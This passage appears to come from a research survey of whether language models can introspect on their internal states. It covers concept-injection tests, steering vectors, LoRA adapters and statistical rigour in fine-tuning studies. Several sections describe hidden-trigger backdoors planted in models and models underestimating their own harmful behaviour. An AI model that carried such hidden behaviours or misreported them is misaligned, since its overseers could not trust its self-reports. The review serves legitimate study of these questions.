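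In the test of positive and negative feeling, the activations drifted towards "positive" whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant across the wider set of tests, but they were small and inconsistent. The new task is also much harder because the model has to discover the goal by trial and error, so failing it is only weak evidence that models can't control their activations.

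### Conflicts between memory and the prompt

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could report a conflict between two beliefs. One prompt states that George Auriol worked in London, then asks where he worked, although the correct answer is Paris. To measure how strongly each answer was present inside the model, they copied its activations into a second prompt that asked it to talk about whatever they represented. They then counted how often each city came up:

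strength of "London" = share of layers and steps whose copied activations produce "London"

They sorted these strengths into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to label new ones.

Singh and colleagues gave their input-only predictor just two names, such as George Auriol and London. It saw neither the question nor the false claim, so it had no sign that there was a conflict. On a test set with equal numbers from each group, the accuracies were:

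| Source of the prediction | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same label | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Predictor given the subject and the false answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Predictor given the true and false answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

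The predictor's lead on Llama's true answers is too small to be meaningful, but it is clearly ahead on the false ones. Singh and colleagues suspect that the predictor picks up simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more easily.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the predictor trained on 450 examples and the model saw only 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to reach these scores, but not that 30 examples are enough to learn how to use that information. Even so, the model could have reached its scores without any access to its activations.

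### Changing the activations without changing the text

Concept injection avoids this problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He added the difference to the model's activations in some trials, and in every trial asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

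A predictor that sees only the prompt can't solve this test, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. But the injection might make the model say "yes" to any question, so Lindsey asked unrelated questions that Claude normally answers "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Smaller models can behave differently. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured how far an injection pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes":

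shift = ln(P(yes) / P(no)) with injection − ln(P(yes) / P(no)) without injection

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift for the question about injected thoughts correlated at 0.999 with the shift for questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and the average difference between them was practically zero. A "yes" from this model was therefore no evidence that it had noticed an injected thought.

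Hahami and colleagues then asked the model which of five sentences contained the injection, since a tendency to say "yes" can't help with that. At the best layer and injection strength, Llama 8B was right about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version with ten sentences, it averaged 16.8% across all settings, compared with 10% for guessing. The model might succeed because the injection draws its attention to one sentence, without recognising that anyone had changed its activations.

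### Questions about another model

The experiment's wording might encourage a "yes" even if a model still says "no" to the green-cheese question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told Qwen during injection that they might have given it the feeling of having hands, and at one setting it agreed 29% of the time. With similar wording, it agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim, so the wording explained only part of the effect.

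They also asked Qwen whether somebody had injected a thought into a different model. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many injection layers it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself. At some early layers, it said "yes" much more often about itself, and they first took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state.

They later withdrew this interpretation. The question about the other model came in a longer prompt, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its "yes" rate fell too. With a shorter question about another model, a gap often remained, but the results depended so much on wording that they were no longer confident in their original conclusion.

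### Does injection just push towards "yes"?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) gives the most detailed reply to the "yes" objection. It tested seven prompt wordings on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Three produced no false alarms and a moderate rate of detection. One of these three invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing, and its result makes it less likely that models claim to detect an injection just to have an excuse to mention the concept. But false alarms rose and detection fell when the prompt described injections with leading hints or didn't explain the experiment.

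The base version of Gemma, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. With so many false alarms, the 40% rate isn't evidence that the model detected the injections.

A single "yes" direction in the activations can't explain all of Gemma's detections of injected concepts. If injection worked by pushing the activations along such a direction, the opposite push should make "yes" less likely. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected. For each pair, they injected the difference between the two concepts, then the same difference reversed. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

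They also traced part of the mechanism. Gemma has internal features that favour a "no" answer by default, and injecting many different concepts suppresses them. Resetting the most important of these features to their normal values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, while resetting the features that most strongly favoured "yes" made no meaningful difference. This is good evidence that, at least in Gemma, injections don't simply push the model towards "yes", but the mechanism could still be responding to anything unusual.

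### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect a change without knowing its content. They injected 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. If the model could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept, but 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

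Correct guesses may not reflect detection either, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct guesses also tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones. Qwen seems to have first detected an anomaly, then either guessed the concept or gradually moved towards it as it wrote.

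Singh and colleagues questioned whether the models were detecting injections at all. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an unusual state is also a trial with an injection, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something was odd. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with apples, while the activations were left alone. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with real injections and none of the ordinary trials.

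Gemma had only two options, "injected" or "not injected", so its answer was a reasonable way to say that something had pushed it towards apples. The researchers therefore added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
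| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama detected that something had happened in 78% of the injection trials, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. It still partly distinguished the two, reporting an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. With the other wording, it scored near chance and tended to answer "injected thought" overall.

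The test may also underestimate what Gemma can do. Singh and colleagues tried injecting at seven layers, and Gemma detected few injections even at their best setting. Macar and colleagues got a detection rate of around 40% by injecting at layer 37, which was not among those seven. Running the three-way test at layer 37 would be a fairer check.

### Two standards for introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, depend causally on that state, and not come from reading its own earlier output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, so a model that simply says "bread" because of an injection doesn't qualify. Lindsey acknowledges that he hasn't demonstrated the fourth condition directly. He argues indirectly that a model must have registered something about its own state, if only that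 it was unusual, before it could answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought.

Singh and colleagues reject this last step. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large, and its reports could be accurate without any representation of its own state. They would want evidence that the model represents the state as its own. One way to start would be to make the activations large without injecting a concept, then inject a concept without making them large, and see which of the two changes the model reports.

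The two sides therefore agree that some models react to a change inside them, but disagree about whether a correct "yes" shows that a model represents that change as its own. The stricter standard is harder to apply. Singh and colleagues have no direct test for it, and say even a model that passed their three-way test wouldn't meet it.

### Requiring the model to beat a predictor

The input-only predictor is useful beyond tests of activations. For any test of self-description, researchers can train a predictor on the questions and correct answers, then require the model to beat it on new questions. A predictor would learn nothing useful about Macbeth's condo preferences from the other characters, because Plunkett and colleagues drew every weight at random. It would also score only 50% if researchers asked equal numbers of risk-seeking and risk-averse models the same question. But it would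 do very well on Agarwal's question about banned ingredients, because the answer was always the same five ingredients.

The comparison is meaningful only if the predictor is good enough. A classifier that ignores word order may do worse than a language model just because it processes text less well. Another language model is a stronger predictor, as in the cross-prediction tests of privileged access, provided that it can't run a copy of the model under test.

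The opposite check keeps the text the same and changes the activation. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. The reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the activation with a different value, most reports did not follow the change, except those on some neurons in early layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that usually accompany it.

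Also training the models on replaced values made their reports follow the changes much better. It improved their reports of natural activations too, especially on text unlike the training data. Tang and colleagues argue that a model should pass both tests, because one that correctly reports only replaced values may be detecting the disturbance while unable to read its ordinary activations.

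## If fine-tuning adds only one steering direction, is that still inference?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new fact while changing very little inside it. Many of the experiments on open models train a LoRA adapter and leave the original weights alone. If *x* is the list of numbers entering a weight matrix *W*, the layer with its adapter computes (leaving out a fixed scaling factor):

output = Wx + BAx

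*W* stays frozen, and training adjusts only *A* and *B*. *A* boils the input down to *r* numbers, where *r* is the adapter's rank. *B* holds *r* directions, which the adapter mixes in proportion to those numbers. What the adapter adds can therefore change with the text. A steering vector *v* is the same whatever the text:

output = Wx + v

If an adapter trained on cautious choices acts like a fixed steering vector *v*, training may have only amplified the concept of caution, which raises the question of whether the model inferred anything.

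### What the adapters add

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, so each adapter could have mixed 64 directions. They ran each adapter on one of its training examples and on an unrelated passage about Nelson before Trafalgar. They recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of both texts, then compared every pair of these 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the risk task, the function 3x + 2 and the hidden city of Tokyo, nearly every similarity was close to 1 or −1.

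The absolute value of cosine similarity doesn't show whether two vectors point in the same or opposite directions, and it ignores their length. The adapter might still have added a large vector at some tokens and a tiny one at others. So the researchers also replaced the adapter with one fixed vector extracted from its outputs. With this vector, Gemma could still answer questions about 3x + 2, though less reliably. Vectors they trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on all three tasks.

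They then looked for the output tokens closest to each extracted vector. For the cautious model, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian, along with "clarinet". These matches were weak, with scores of 0.07 to 0.08. The Tokyo vector matched meaningless fragments such as "teger" with scores of 0.06 to 0.07. The evidence therefore comes from the words' meanings, which the researchers judged by hand. So many words for caution and reduction are unlikely to appear by chance, but nothing comparable links the Tokyo vector to Tokyo.

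### Results that complicate the account

Gemma failed the function and city tests with adapters on all layers but did better with single-layer adapters. This suggests that the same documents allow at least two solutions, one that only predicts similar documents and one that also answers new kinds of question. The data alone don't determine which one a model learns.

The trained vectors also differ from the obvious ones. For a city with a code name, the obvious vector is the model's average activation for "London" minus its activation for the code name, and adding this in an early layer works well. But the trained vectors had very low similarity to the obvious ones, and a function's trained vector was no closer to its own obvious vector than to those of other functions. Training again from a different random start also produced a rather different vector. Evidently, the direction that training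 finds for London is one of many that have the same effect on the answers.

The risk results have a similar problem. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that changed how four other models gambled were nearly at right angles to those that changed how the models described themselves. Removing everything that one set shared with the other left 92% to 102% of its effect. When the researchers added one direction of each kind with opposite signs, the models' gambling and self-descriptions shifted in opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases. A single vector can still change both if it is a sum of the two kinds of direction. But training on choices rewards only the part that changes choices, and the steering account doesn't explain why the vector also includes the part that changes self-descriptions.

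In the hidden-trigger experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to make risky choices when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. Betley and colleagues had found that models trained like this could report having a trigger. Gemma learned the behaviour almost perfectly with either an adapter or a vector, but scored below the untrained model when asked about it. Because the adapter failed too, the result doesn't show that a vector is too simple for the task.

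A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. The researchers added the same vector to the last token every time, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up a signal that favours risk from the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original attention queries (the part of the computation that determines where the model attends), the trigger stopped working.

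Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, show that a model can have a direction for a behaviour and still not report it. They gave copies of Qwen3-14B seven hidden behaviours, such as replying in French after a rare trigger. For each behaviour, they computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on its training prompts and on ordinary ones. They then trained an extra adapter to keep that direction active while the model answered general questions about itself. With the adapter, the models correctly reported all seven behaviours, though not every time. Using a random direction of the same size produced no correct reports.

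Steering with the directions alone didn't work on the one dataset tested. The training also needed a separate term to keep the model describing its habit in English, because otherwise it could switch to French. So the same direction can lead a model to describe a behaviour or to perform it, depending on what the rest of the network does with it.

### One direction is enough for a self-description

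Bozoukov and colleagues went down to rank 1, the smallest possible adapter, on a single layer. They trained models to take financial risks, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. This is the share of answers about each behaviour that they counted as self-aware:

| What they added to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
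|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One vector extracted from the adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| One vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The step from the second row to the third is less surprising than it looks. At rank 1, *A* produces a single number and *B* holds a single direction, so the adapter can only add multiples of one vector, and its output is guaranteed to have one main direction. The new finding is that the vector works at a fixed strength, without the adapter adjusting it to the text. Wang and colleagues' parallel vectors are better evidence that training tends to produce one direction, because their adapters could have used 64.

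Bozoukov and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B separately on risk and on insecure code, and compared the resulting directions. Corresponding vectors from the two tasks, such as the two trained directly, had similarities between −0.01 and 0.02. When they removed the code directions from the risk vectors, at least 92% of answers about risk were still self-aware. This counts against a general "self-awareness" direction that fine-tuning switches on. It doesn't rule out a shared mechanism later in the model that converts either direction into words, because such a mechanism could take many unrelated directions as input.

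### The dispute over "reasoning"

In the discussion that followed *Connecting the Dots*, one reader argued that the results were unsurprising. A model can already write, calculate with and answer questions about x − 176 when it appears in the prompt, so fine-tuning only has to link the code name to that function. Thousands of small training steps strengthen the link because it improves the model's predictions, and the other abilities the model needs come from pretraining. On this view, calling the result "reasoning" makes sense only if a model reasons every time it outputs a token.

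Those who still call this inference reply that the link to strengthen isn't stated anywhere in the data. They count finding the right concept from individually inconclusive documents as the inference, even if it happens through gradient descent.

The researchers also replied that their models were much more reliable at predicting examples like those in training than at stating the latent fact. The model that gave mostly correct outputs for the function 1.75x often failed to define it. If training had only connected the name to a concept the model could already discuss, its definitions should be about as good as its outputs. The link may instead be good enough for the model to calculate outputs but too rough for it to name the function.

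The answer depends largely on what "inference" means. Fitting a line to scattered points also selects a slope that no single point determines. Statisticians call that inference, but few people would call it reasoning. Evans requires "non-trivial reasoning" but counts inductive conclusions and allows the reasoning to happen during training. By that standard, there is a good case that identifying Paris from hundreds of noisy distances counts as reasoning. If "reasoning" instead means a series of steps inside the model, showing it requires evidence of those steps, which a constant vector doesn't provide.

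How much the model must already have is an empirical question. The linking account is hard to test if "a concept the model already has" includes anything the model could describe when prompted, such as x + 883, because the account then covers nearly every success and explains little about why x + 5 failed. It does predict trouble when the concept is missing. Park's small models fit that prediction, since after training on distances they couldn't use the new cities' locations in other tasks.

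A separate disagreement concerns introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey argues that a model needs privileged access to its own internals to describe its attitude to risk. He thinks the steering result suggests this ability comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. The two cases are alike in that a vector changes the model's state and the model then describes itself accurately.

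But Lindsey doesn't count a model as aware of a state that merely makes it more likely to say a word. The case looks very similar when a vector makes "cautious" more likely and the model is then asked to describe itself in one word. Unlike his injection test, the usual questions about risk don't require the model to notice anything unusual.

### A push towards a concept, or knowledge about a subject?

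One way to find out is to ask the same model about somebody else:

specific effect = rise in self-rating − rise in rating of someone else

Suppose a model rates its own appetite for risk at 30 out of 100 before training and 80 afterwards. If its rating of a careful accountant's appetite for risk rises from 10 to 55, only 5 points of the model's 50-point rise are specific to the model, and the other 45 are a general push towards risk. A careful accountant is a better comparison than another AI system, because a model might sensibly assume that other systems resemble it. Questions about unrelated things, such as whether a quiet village is dangerous, would show how far the push extends.

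Wang and colleagues asked the risk-trained models only about themselves. Their Trafalgar passage shows that the adapter pushes in the same direction on irrelevant text, which makes a general effect plausible but not certain, because the hidden-trigger result shows that a constant push can have different effects on different prompts. Bozoukov and colleagues checked an unrelated behaviour and found that adding a risk vector made Qwen call its code insecure in only 18% to 22% of answers, compared with about 85% for the code vectors. The risk vector therefore isn't a general push towards unflattering self-descriptions, but it could still make the model describe everyone as reckless, not only itself.

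*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered a model with a vector for an emotion such as pain while the model reported on its own state. In one control, the model judged the tone of a neutral passage by someone else under the same steering. In another, an unsteered model read the steered model's answer as if a stranger had written it. At the higher of two steering strengths, the model named pain in its self-reports about as often as the steering made it produce the word anyway. The unsteered model also recognised emotion that the steered model hadn't reported. These results are what we would expect if the vector affects the model's writing without giving it any knowledge of its own state.

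An unrelated comparison question can miss a push towards "yes" that appears only in prompts like the one under test. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general push towards "yes" when they asked Qwen plain questions with obvious negative answers, but it often said "yes" when asked about thoughts injected into another model. *Strangers to Themselves* asked about AI agents in general, but mainly about behaviour the models already had.

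Experiments with many subjects already include this check. The shuffled-prompt baseline provides it for the functions and cities. The experiment with random preferences for 100 characters is a stricter test, because a constant steering direction would help with some characters and hurt with others. A model might store a separate direction for each name, but that would still be knowledge about a particular subject.

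### Do the choice and the report use the same weights?

Atkinson and colleagues used such characters to test whether an accurate report comes from the same computation as the choices it describes. They started from two checkpoints of one Qwen3-32B training run. The earlier checkpoint made good choices but reported them poorly, while the later one did both well. They froze each checkpoint and trained a small adapter on top of it on one new character. The main comparison used 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but the correlation between reports and choices was above 0.9 for one and below 0.3 for the other.

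For every output of the small adapter, they estimated its contribution to the choice by switching the adapter on gradually and tracking the effect. They did the same for the numbers in the report. This gives two long lists of scores, which they compared:

attribution similarity = cosine similarity(scores for choice, scores for report)

The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The method doesn't use information about whether the report is right, so in principle it could help with reports that nobody can check.

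These scores only estimate cause and effect, so the researchers also intervened by keeping only the adapter matrices that mattered most for one task and testing them on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports depend on more of the same parts of the adapter.

The higher similarity among accurate reporters is weaker evidence that the sharing makes their reports accurate. All 32 accurate reporters were built on the later checkpoint and all 32 inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint, so anything else that changed between the two could also have raised the similarity. Comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint avoids this problem, but there similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The test also can't reliably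 classify a single model, because scores varied so widely among the accurate reporters (a standard deviation of 0.26) that many of them scored like inaccurate ones.

An experiment on the smaller Qwen3-14B supports the idea that it matters which layers are trained. Reports had been markedly better when the researchers trained only early layers. When they trained only later layers, the reports' correlation with the choices was about zero or negative, so training fewer weights is not enough to improve the reports.

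### When the same mechanism gives a false answer

Even a link that is specific to one subject can be wrong. Huang and colleagues studied how this happens in a transformer with one attention layer, which is small enough to analyse mathematically. The training data covered 80 people in 20 groups of four. Everyone in a group had the same city and language, but the data included the language of only one person per group. The model then had to give the language of the other three.

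They trained one version that kept two of the layer's matrices separate, as real transformers do, and another that merged them into a single matrix. Both can represent exactly the same answers, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices got the new answers right. The merged version did no better than guessing among the 20 languages.

The difference comes from how gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit equally well. With a single matrix, it favours small individual entries, so it leaves a person's language entries blank if training never used them. With two matrices multiplied together, it favours solutions built from a few shared patterns. The cheapest solution then gives everybody in a group the same pattern, including the language. Under the paper's assumptions, the right answer's lead over any wrong answer is at least:

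lead ≥ min(√(people with known language / people without), 1)

Here the training answers have a lead of at least 1. With one known language for every three unknown ones, the lead on new people is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. The formula does not depend on whether cities and languages are really connected, so the model would extend an accidental link just as readily.

The five larger models also extended arbitrary links. When the researchers paired sports with kinds of music at random, the right answer's average rank among ten candidates was between 0.17 and 1.28 (0 is the top rank, and random ranking would give 4.5). Qwen scored 0.40 on this task, although it did no better than chance when cities were paired with the wrong languages. It could therefore learn an arbitrary link, and it probably failed on the cities because its prior contradicted the new pairs. The theory leaves out priors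 because the small model starts without any.

The small transformer also reaches the right language without first looking up the city, because a single layer can't perform two steps in sequence. Its answer depends on the training data and goes beyond anything stated there, so it meets the counterfactual condition for inference. But the model has only extended a pattern that held without exception in its training examples. A harder test would include exceptions, such as a city where three of the five people with known languages speak French and two speak German. If the model's confidence in French for a new resident followed that proportion, that would be better evidence that the model weighs its training examples.

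## How many fine-tuned models and which statistics make a small effect credible?

A fine-tuned model can answer thousands of questions, but all its answers come from one training run, with one set of code names and one order of documents. If the code name for Paris happens to suggest France, it will do so in every answer. Asking more questions measures that model more precisely but doesn't show whether the next fine-tuned model would behave the same way. The fine-tuned model is therefore usually the independent unit for a claim about what a kind of training does.

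As an invented example, suppose that models trained in the same way average about 50% accuracy, but that their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With *m* models and *k* questions for each, the standard error of the average is about:

SE = √(10²/m + 50²/(mk))

The 50 is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Models | Questions per model | Total answers | Standard error |
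|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |

Treating the 1,000 answers in the first row as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, about six times too small.

*Connecting the Dots* avoids this mistake by calculating its error bars across fine-tuned models. In the hidden-city task, each GPT-3.5 model answered 600 prompts for most types of multiple-choice question. Ten models gave 6,000 answers per type, but the error bars are based on a sample size of ten. Berglund and colleagues based most of their chatbot results on three training runs with the same documents and test questions but different random seeds, so their error bars don't show how much the results would change with a different set of rewordings.

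The number of models also limits how strong the evidence can be. If two kinds of training have the same effect, any ranking of the resulting models is equally likely. The chance that every model in the expected group outscores every model in the other group is then:

| Models per group | Chance of perfect separation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 70 |
| 5 | 1 in 252 |
| 12 | 1 in 2,704,156 |

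With one model per group, as in the experiment on sports teams and politics, the ranking is almost no evidence unless we know from other sources how much results vary between training runs. Three models per group can just reach the conventional 5% threshold, but only if the groups' scores don't overlap.

A large effect can be detected with few fine-tuned models. Five per condition were probably enough for the reinforcement-learning experiment with Pangolin, because only one group ever discovered the reward for German.

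### Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin

The Coins experiment needed more models because its effect was small. Each model's training data covered four coins, called KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and 80% of the time for the other half. The biases of particular coins varied between runs, so a model couldn't guess the answer from a coin's name.

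The researchers then told each model that they had flipped a coin 100 times, and asked whether 70 or 80 heads was more likely. Every model preferred 80, so counting preferred answers would have made exactly half of the models right. (This preference may not have been a mistake. Models trained on a 70% coin had learned to predict its favoured side about 82% of the time, so 80 was closer to what they had learned.)

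The models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly, though, and from the probabilities the researchers correctly classified 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. If the probabilities were uninformative and each classification was a coin flip, the chance of doing at least as well on GPT-3.5 would be:

P(22 or more out of 24) = (276 + 24 + 1) / 2²⁴ = 301 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.00002

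There are 276 ways to get exactly two models wrong, 24 ways to get one wrong and one way to get none wrong. For GPT-4, the chance of eight out of eight is 1 in 256, or about 0.004.

This calculation assumes that the training runs were independent, that the two groups differed only in the coins' bias, and that the researchers fixed the cut-off between "70% model" and "80% model" before they saw the results. The last assumption is doubtful. Every model would have counted as an 80% model with a cut-off at 50% probability, so the researchers must have used a higher one, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose it.

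If they picked the cut-off that worked best, they were more likely to get a high score by luck. There are 2,704,156 possible ways to order 12 models of each kind by probability, and in 276 of them some cut-off classifies at least 22 of the 24 models correctly. The chance of doing this well by luck is therefore about 0.0001, nearly six times the original figure. For GPT-4, the chance rises to 1 in 70, or 0.014.

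The GPT-3.5 result is still very unlikely to be luck, but the GPT-4 result is only moderately strong on its own. Other wordings of the question gave similar results. A cleaner method would be to choose the cut-off using some of the models and then classify the others with it.

### When the grader creates the effect

Training more models doesn't help if the grading is wrong in the same way each time. Berglund and colleagues attributed the rise from 2% to 6% in their first chatbot experiment to noisy grading of a single task.

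The task was probably Albatross, the chatbot that answers incorrectly. The researchers graded the other six with simple rules, such as checking whether a reply contained the right calling code. Incorrect answers were harder to recognise, so they had ChatGPT judge them. The score is an average over seven tasks, so one task alone would have to rise by 28 points to raise the average by 4. With 100 questions per chatbot, that means 28 more replies marked as correct.

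A grader that makes errors doesn't necessarily create an effect. Let *t* be the share of replies that are really correct, *h* the share of correct replies that the grader accepts and *f* the share of wrong replies that it accepts:

measured score = h × t + f × (1 − t)

If neither model can do the task, *t* is zero and the measured score is *f*. Their scores then differ only if the grader accepts their wrong replies at different rates. Fine-tuning can cause this by changing how a model writes.

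Albatross has a related problem, because its questions are true-or-false and a false answer counts as success. A model that answers at random will get credit half the time, while one that rambles will get none. If fine-tuning on short sentences made GPT-3 more likely to give a plain yes or no, its score could have risen without the model learning anything about Albatross. The researchers don't report whether this happened.

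The best check is to have people grade a random sample of replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each one. Reading the replies can also reveal faults in the automated grading. Berglund and colleagues noticed that text in capitals caused errors in the program that detected German, so they marked any reply more than two-thirds in capitals as wrong.

### Choosing among prompts and seeds

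Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 with seven prompt formats after the same kind of fine-tuning. Its average accuracy ranged from 5% to 42% across the formats, with a mean of about 25%. Their main figure, about 37%, came from the second-best format. They chose it because it was simple, did better than the other simple format and didn't encourage the model to recite the description first. These reasons are sensible, but the choice was based partly on the format's score. They published all seven results, so readers can see how much the main figure depends on the choice of format.

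Publishing only the best of several results makes a false positive much more likely. If there is no effect and each of seven prompts has a 5% chance of seeming to show one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The chance would be somewhat lower for prompts tested on the same models, because their results tend to be correlated. Training seven models with different random seeds and reporting the best one carries the full 30% risk.

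### Claims fixed before the final test

Researchers can limit this kind of selection by exploring one part of the data freely and keeping the rest for a single final test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts and settings on development data. Before scoring any predictions on the test set, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, with numerical limits and the wording they would use if a claim failed. Nine held, one held partly and three failed.

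Two of the failures involved effects that had looked substantial in development:

| Effect on the correlation | Development data | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage for predicting oneself, misuse under pressure | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Advantage for predicting oneself, academic questions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Gain from basing practice scenarios on the real test items | +0.22 | −0.01 |

The first two rows both concern the claim that any self-knowledge would be concentrated in these two evaluations. Without the final test, the development results could have supported a paper claiming that models have self-knowledge in certain areas. The last row concerns a different method, in which the researchers predicted a model's behaviour by running it on newly written scenarios.

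Some of the nine successes were easy to achieve. The researchers set several upper limits 0.10 above the development result, so the claim that self-reports would be weak allowed a correlation of up to 0.17, and the correlation in the test was 0.03. They also added one of their more striking findings, the 15-point favourable bias in models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour, only after seeing the test results. They had predicted beforehand only that models' estimates would be too low on average in every evaluation, and that prediction held.

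### How large could an undetected effect be?

"No significant difference" can mean that an effect is tiny or that the experiment was too small to find it. The confidence interval distinguishes the two. Here are two comparisons from the same final test, neither of them significant:

| Comparison | Difference in correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model itself, minus questions about AI agents in general | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
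| Self-reports of frontier models, minus those of smaller models | +0.02 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

Before the test, Blandfort and Pawar had decided that a difference below 0.05 would be too small to matter. They set this margin at one-fifth of the correlation their best way of asking models had reached in development. An equivalence test succeeds only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05, and neither interval does. But the first rules out an advantage of 0.05 or more for questions about the model itself. The second is compatible with an advantage of 0.17, so the third failure was that the researchers couldn't support their planned claim that frontier models were no better.

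A researcher can also report the smallest margin that the data support. For a positive estimate at the 5% level, this is:

margin = estimate + 1.645 × standard error

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method on tests that altered a model's internal computation in some trials and asked whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that an altered trial looked more "changed" than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the score was 50.07%, and the data ruled out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points.

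A bound like this is useful only if the test could have detected a real ability. Ferrara checked this by training a copy of one model to report such changes, and it classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials without an error. (Even a perfect score on 100 trials leaves room for a true error rate of nearly 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.)

Although the bound is based on 11,216 pairs, they all came from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, so it is weak evidence about other models. The six others had fewer than 100 usable pairs each, too few for a precise estimate. Mistral scored 52.7% on 74 pairs in the smaller test but 50.11% on 3,646 pairs in the larger one.

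The bound also depends on how answers are scored. Ferrara left out pairs with an unreadable answer. Counting those answers as "no change" made the estimated effect negative and about 30 times as large, because altered trials produced more unreadable answers. The narrow interval covers random variation under one scoring rule, but not uncertainty about which rule to use.

A bound on one kind of answer also doesn't apply to other kinds. In every readable trial of the smaller test, Qwen said that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered trials and 0.86 in unaltered ones. Confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial 64.7% of the time. This was the strongest result among eight models, and Ferrara didn't correct for selecting it, so it needs a new test.

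### What closed services add

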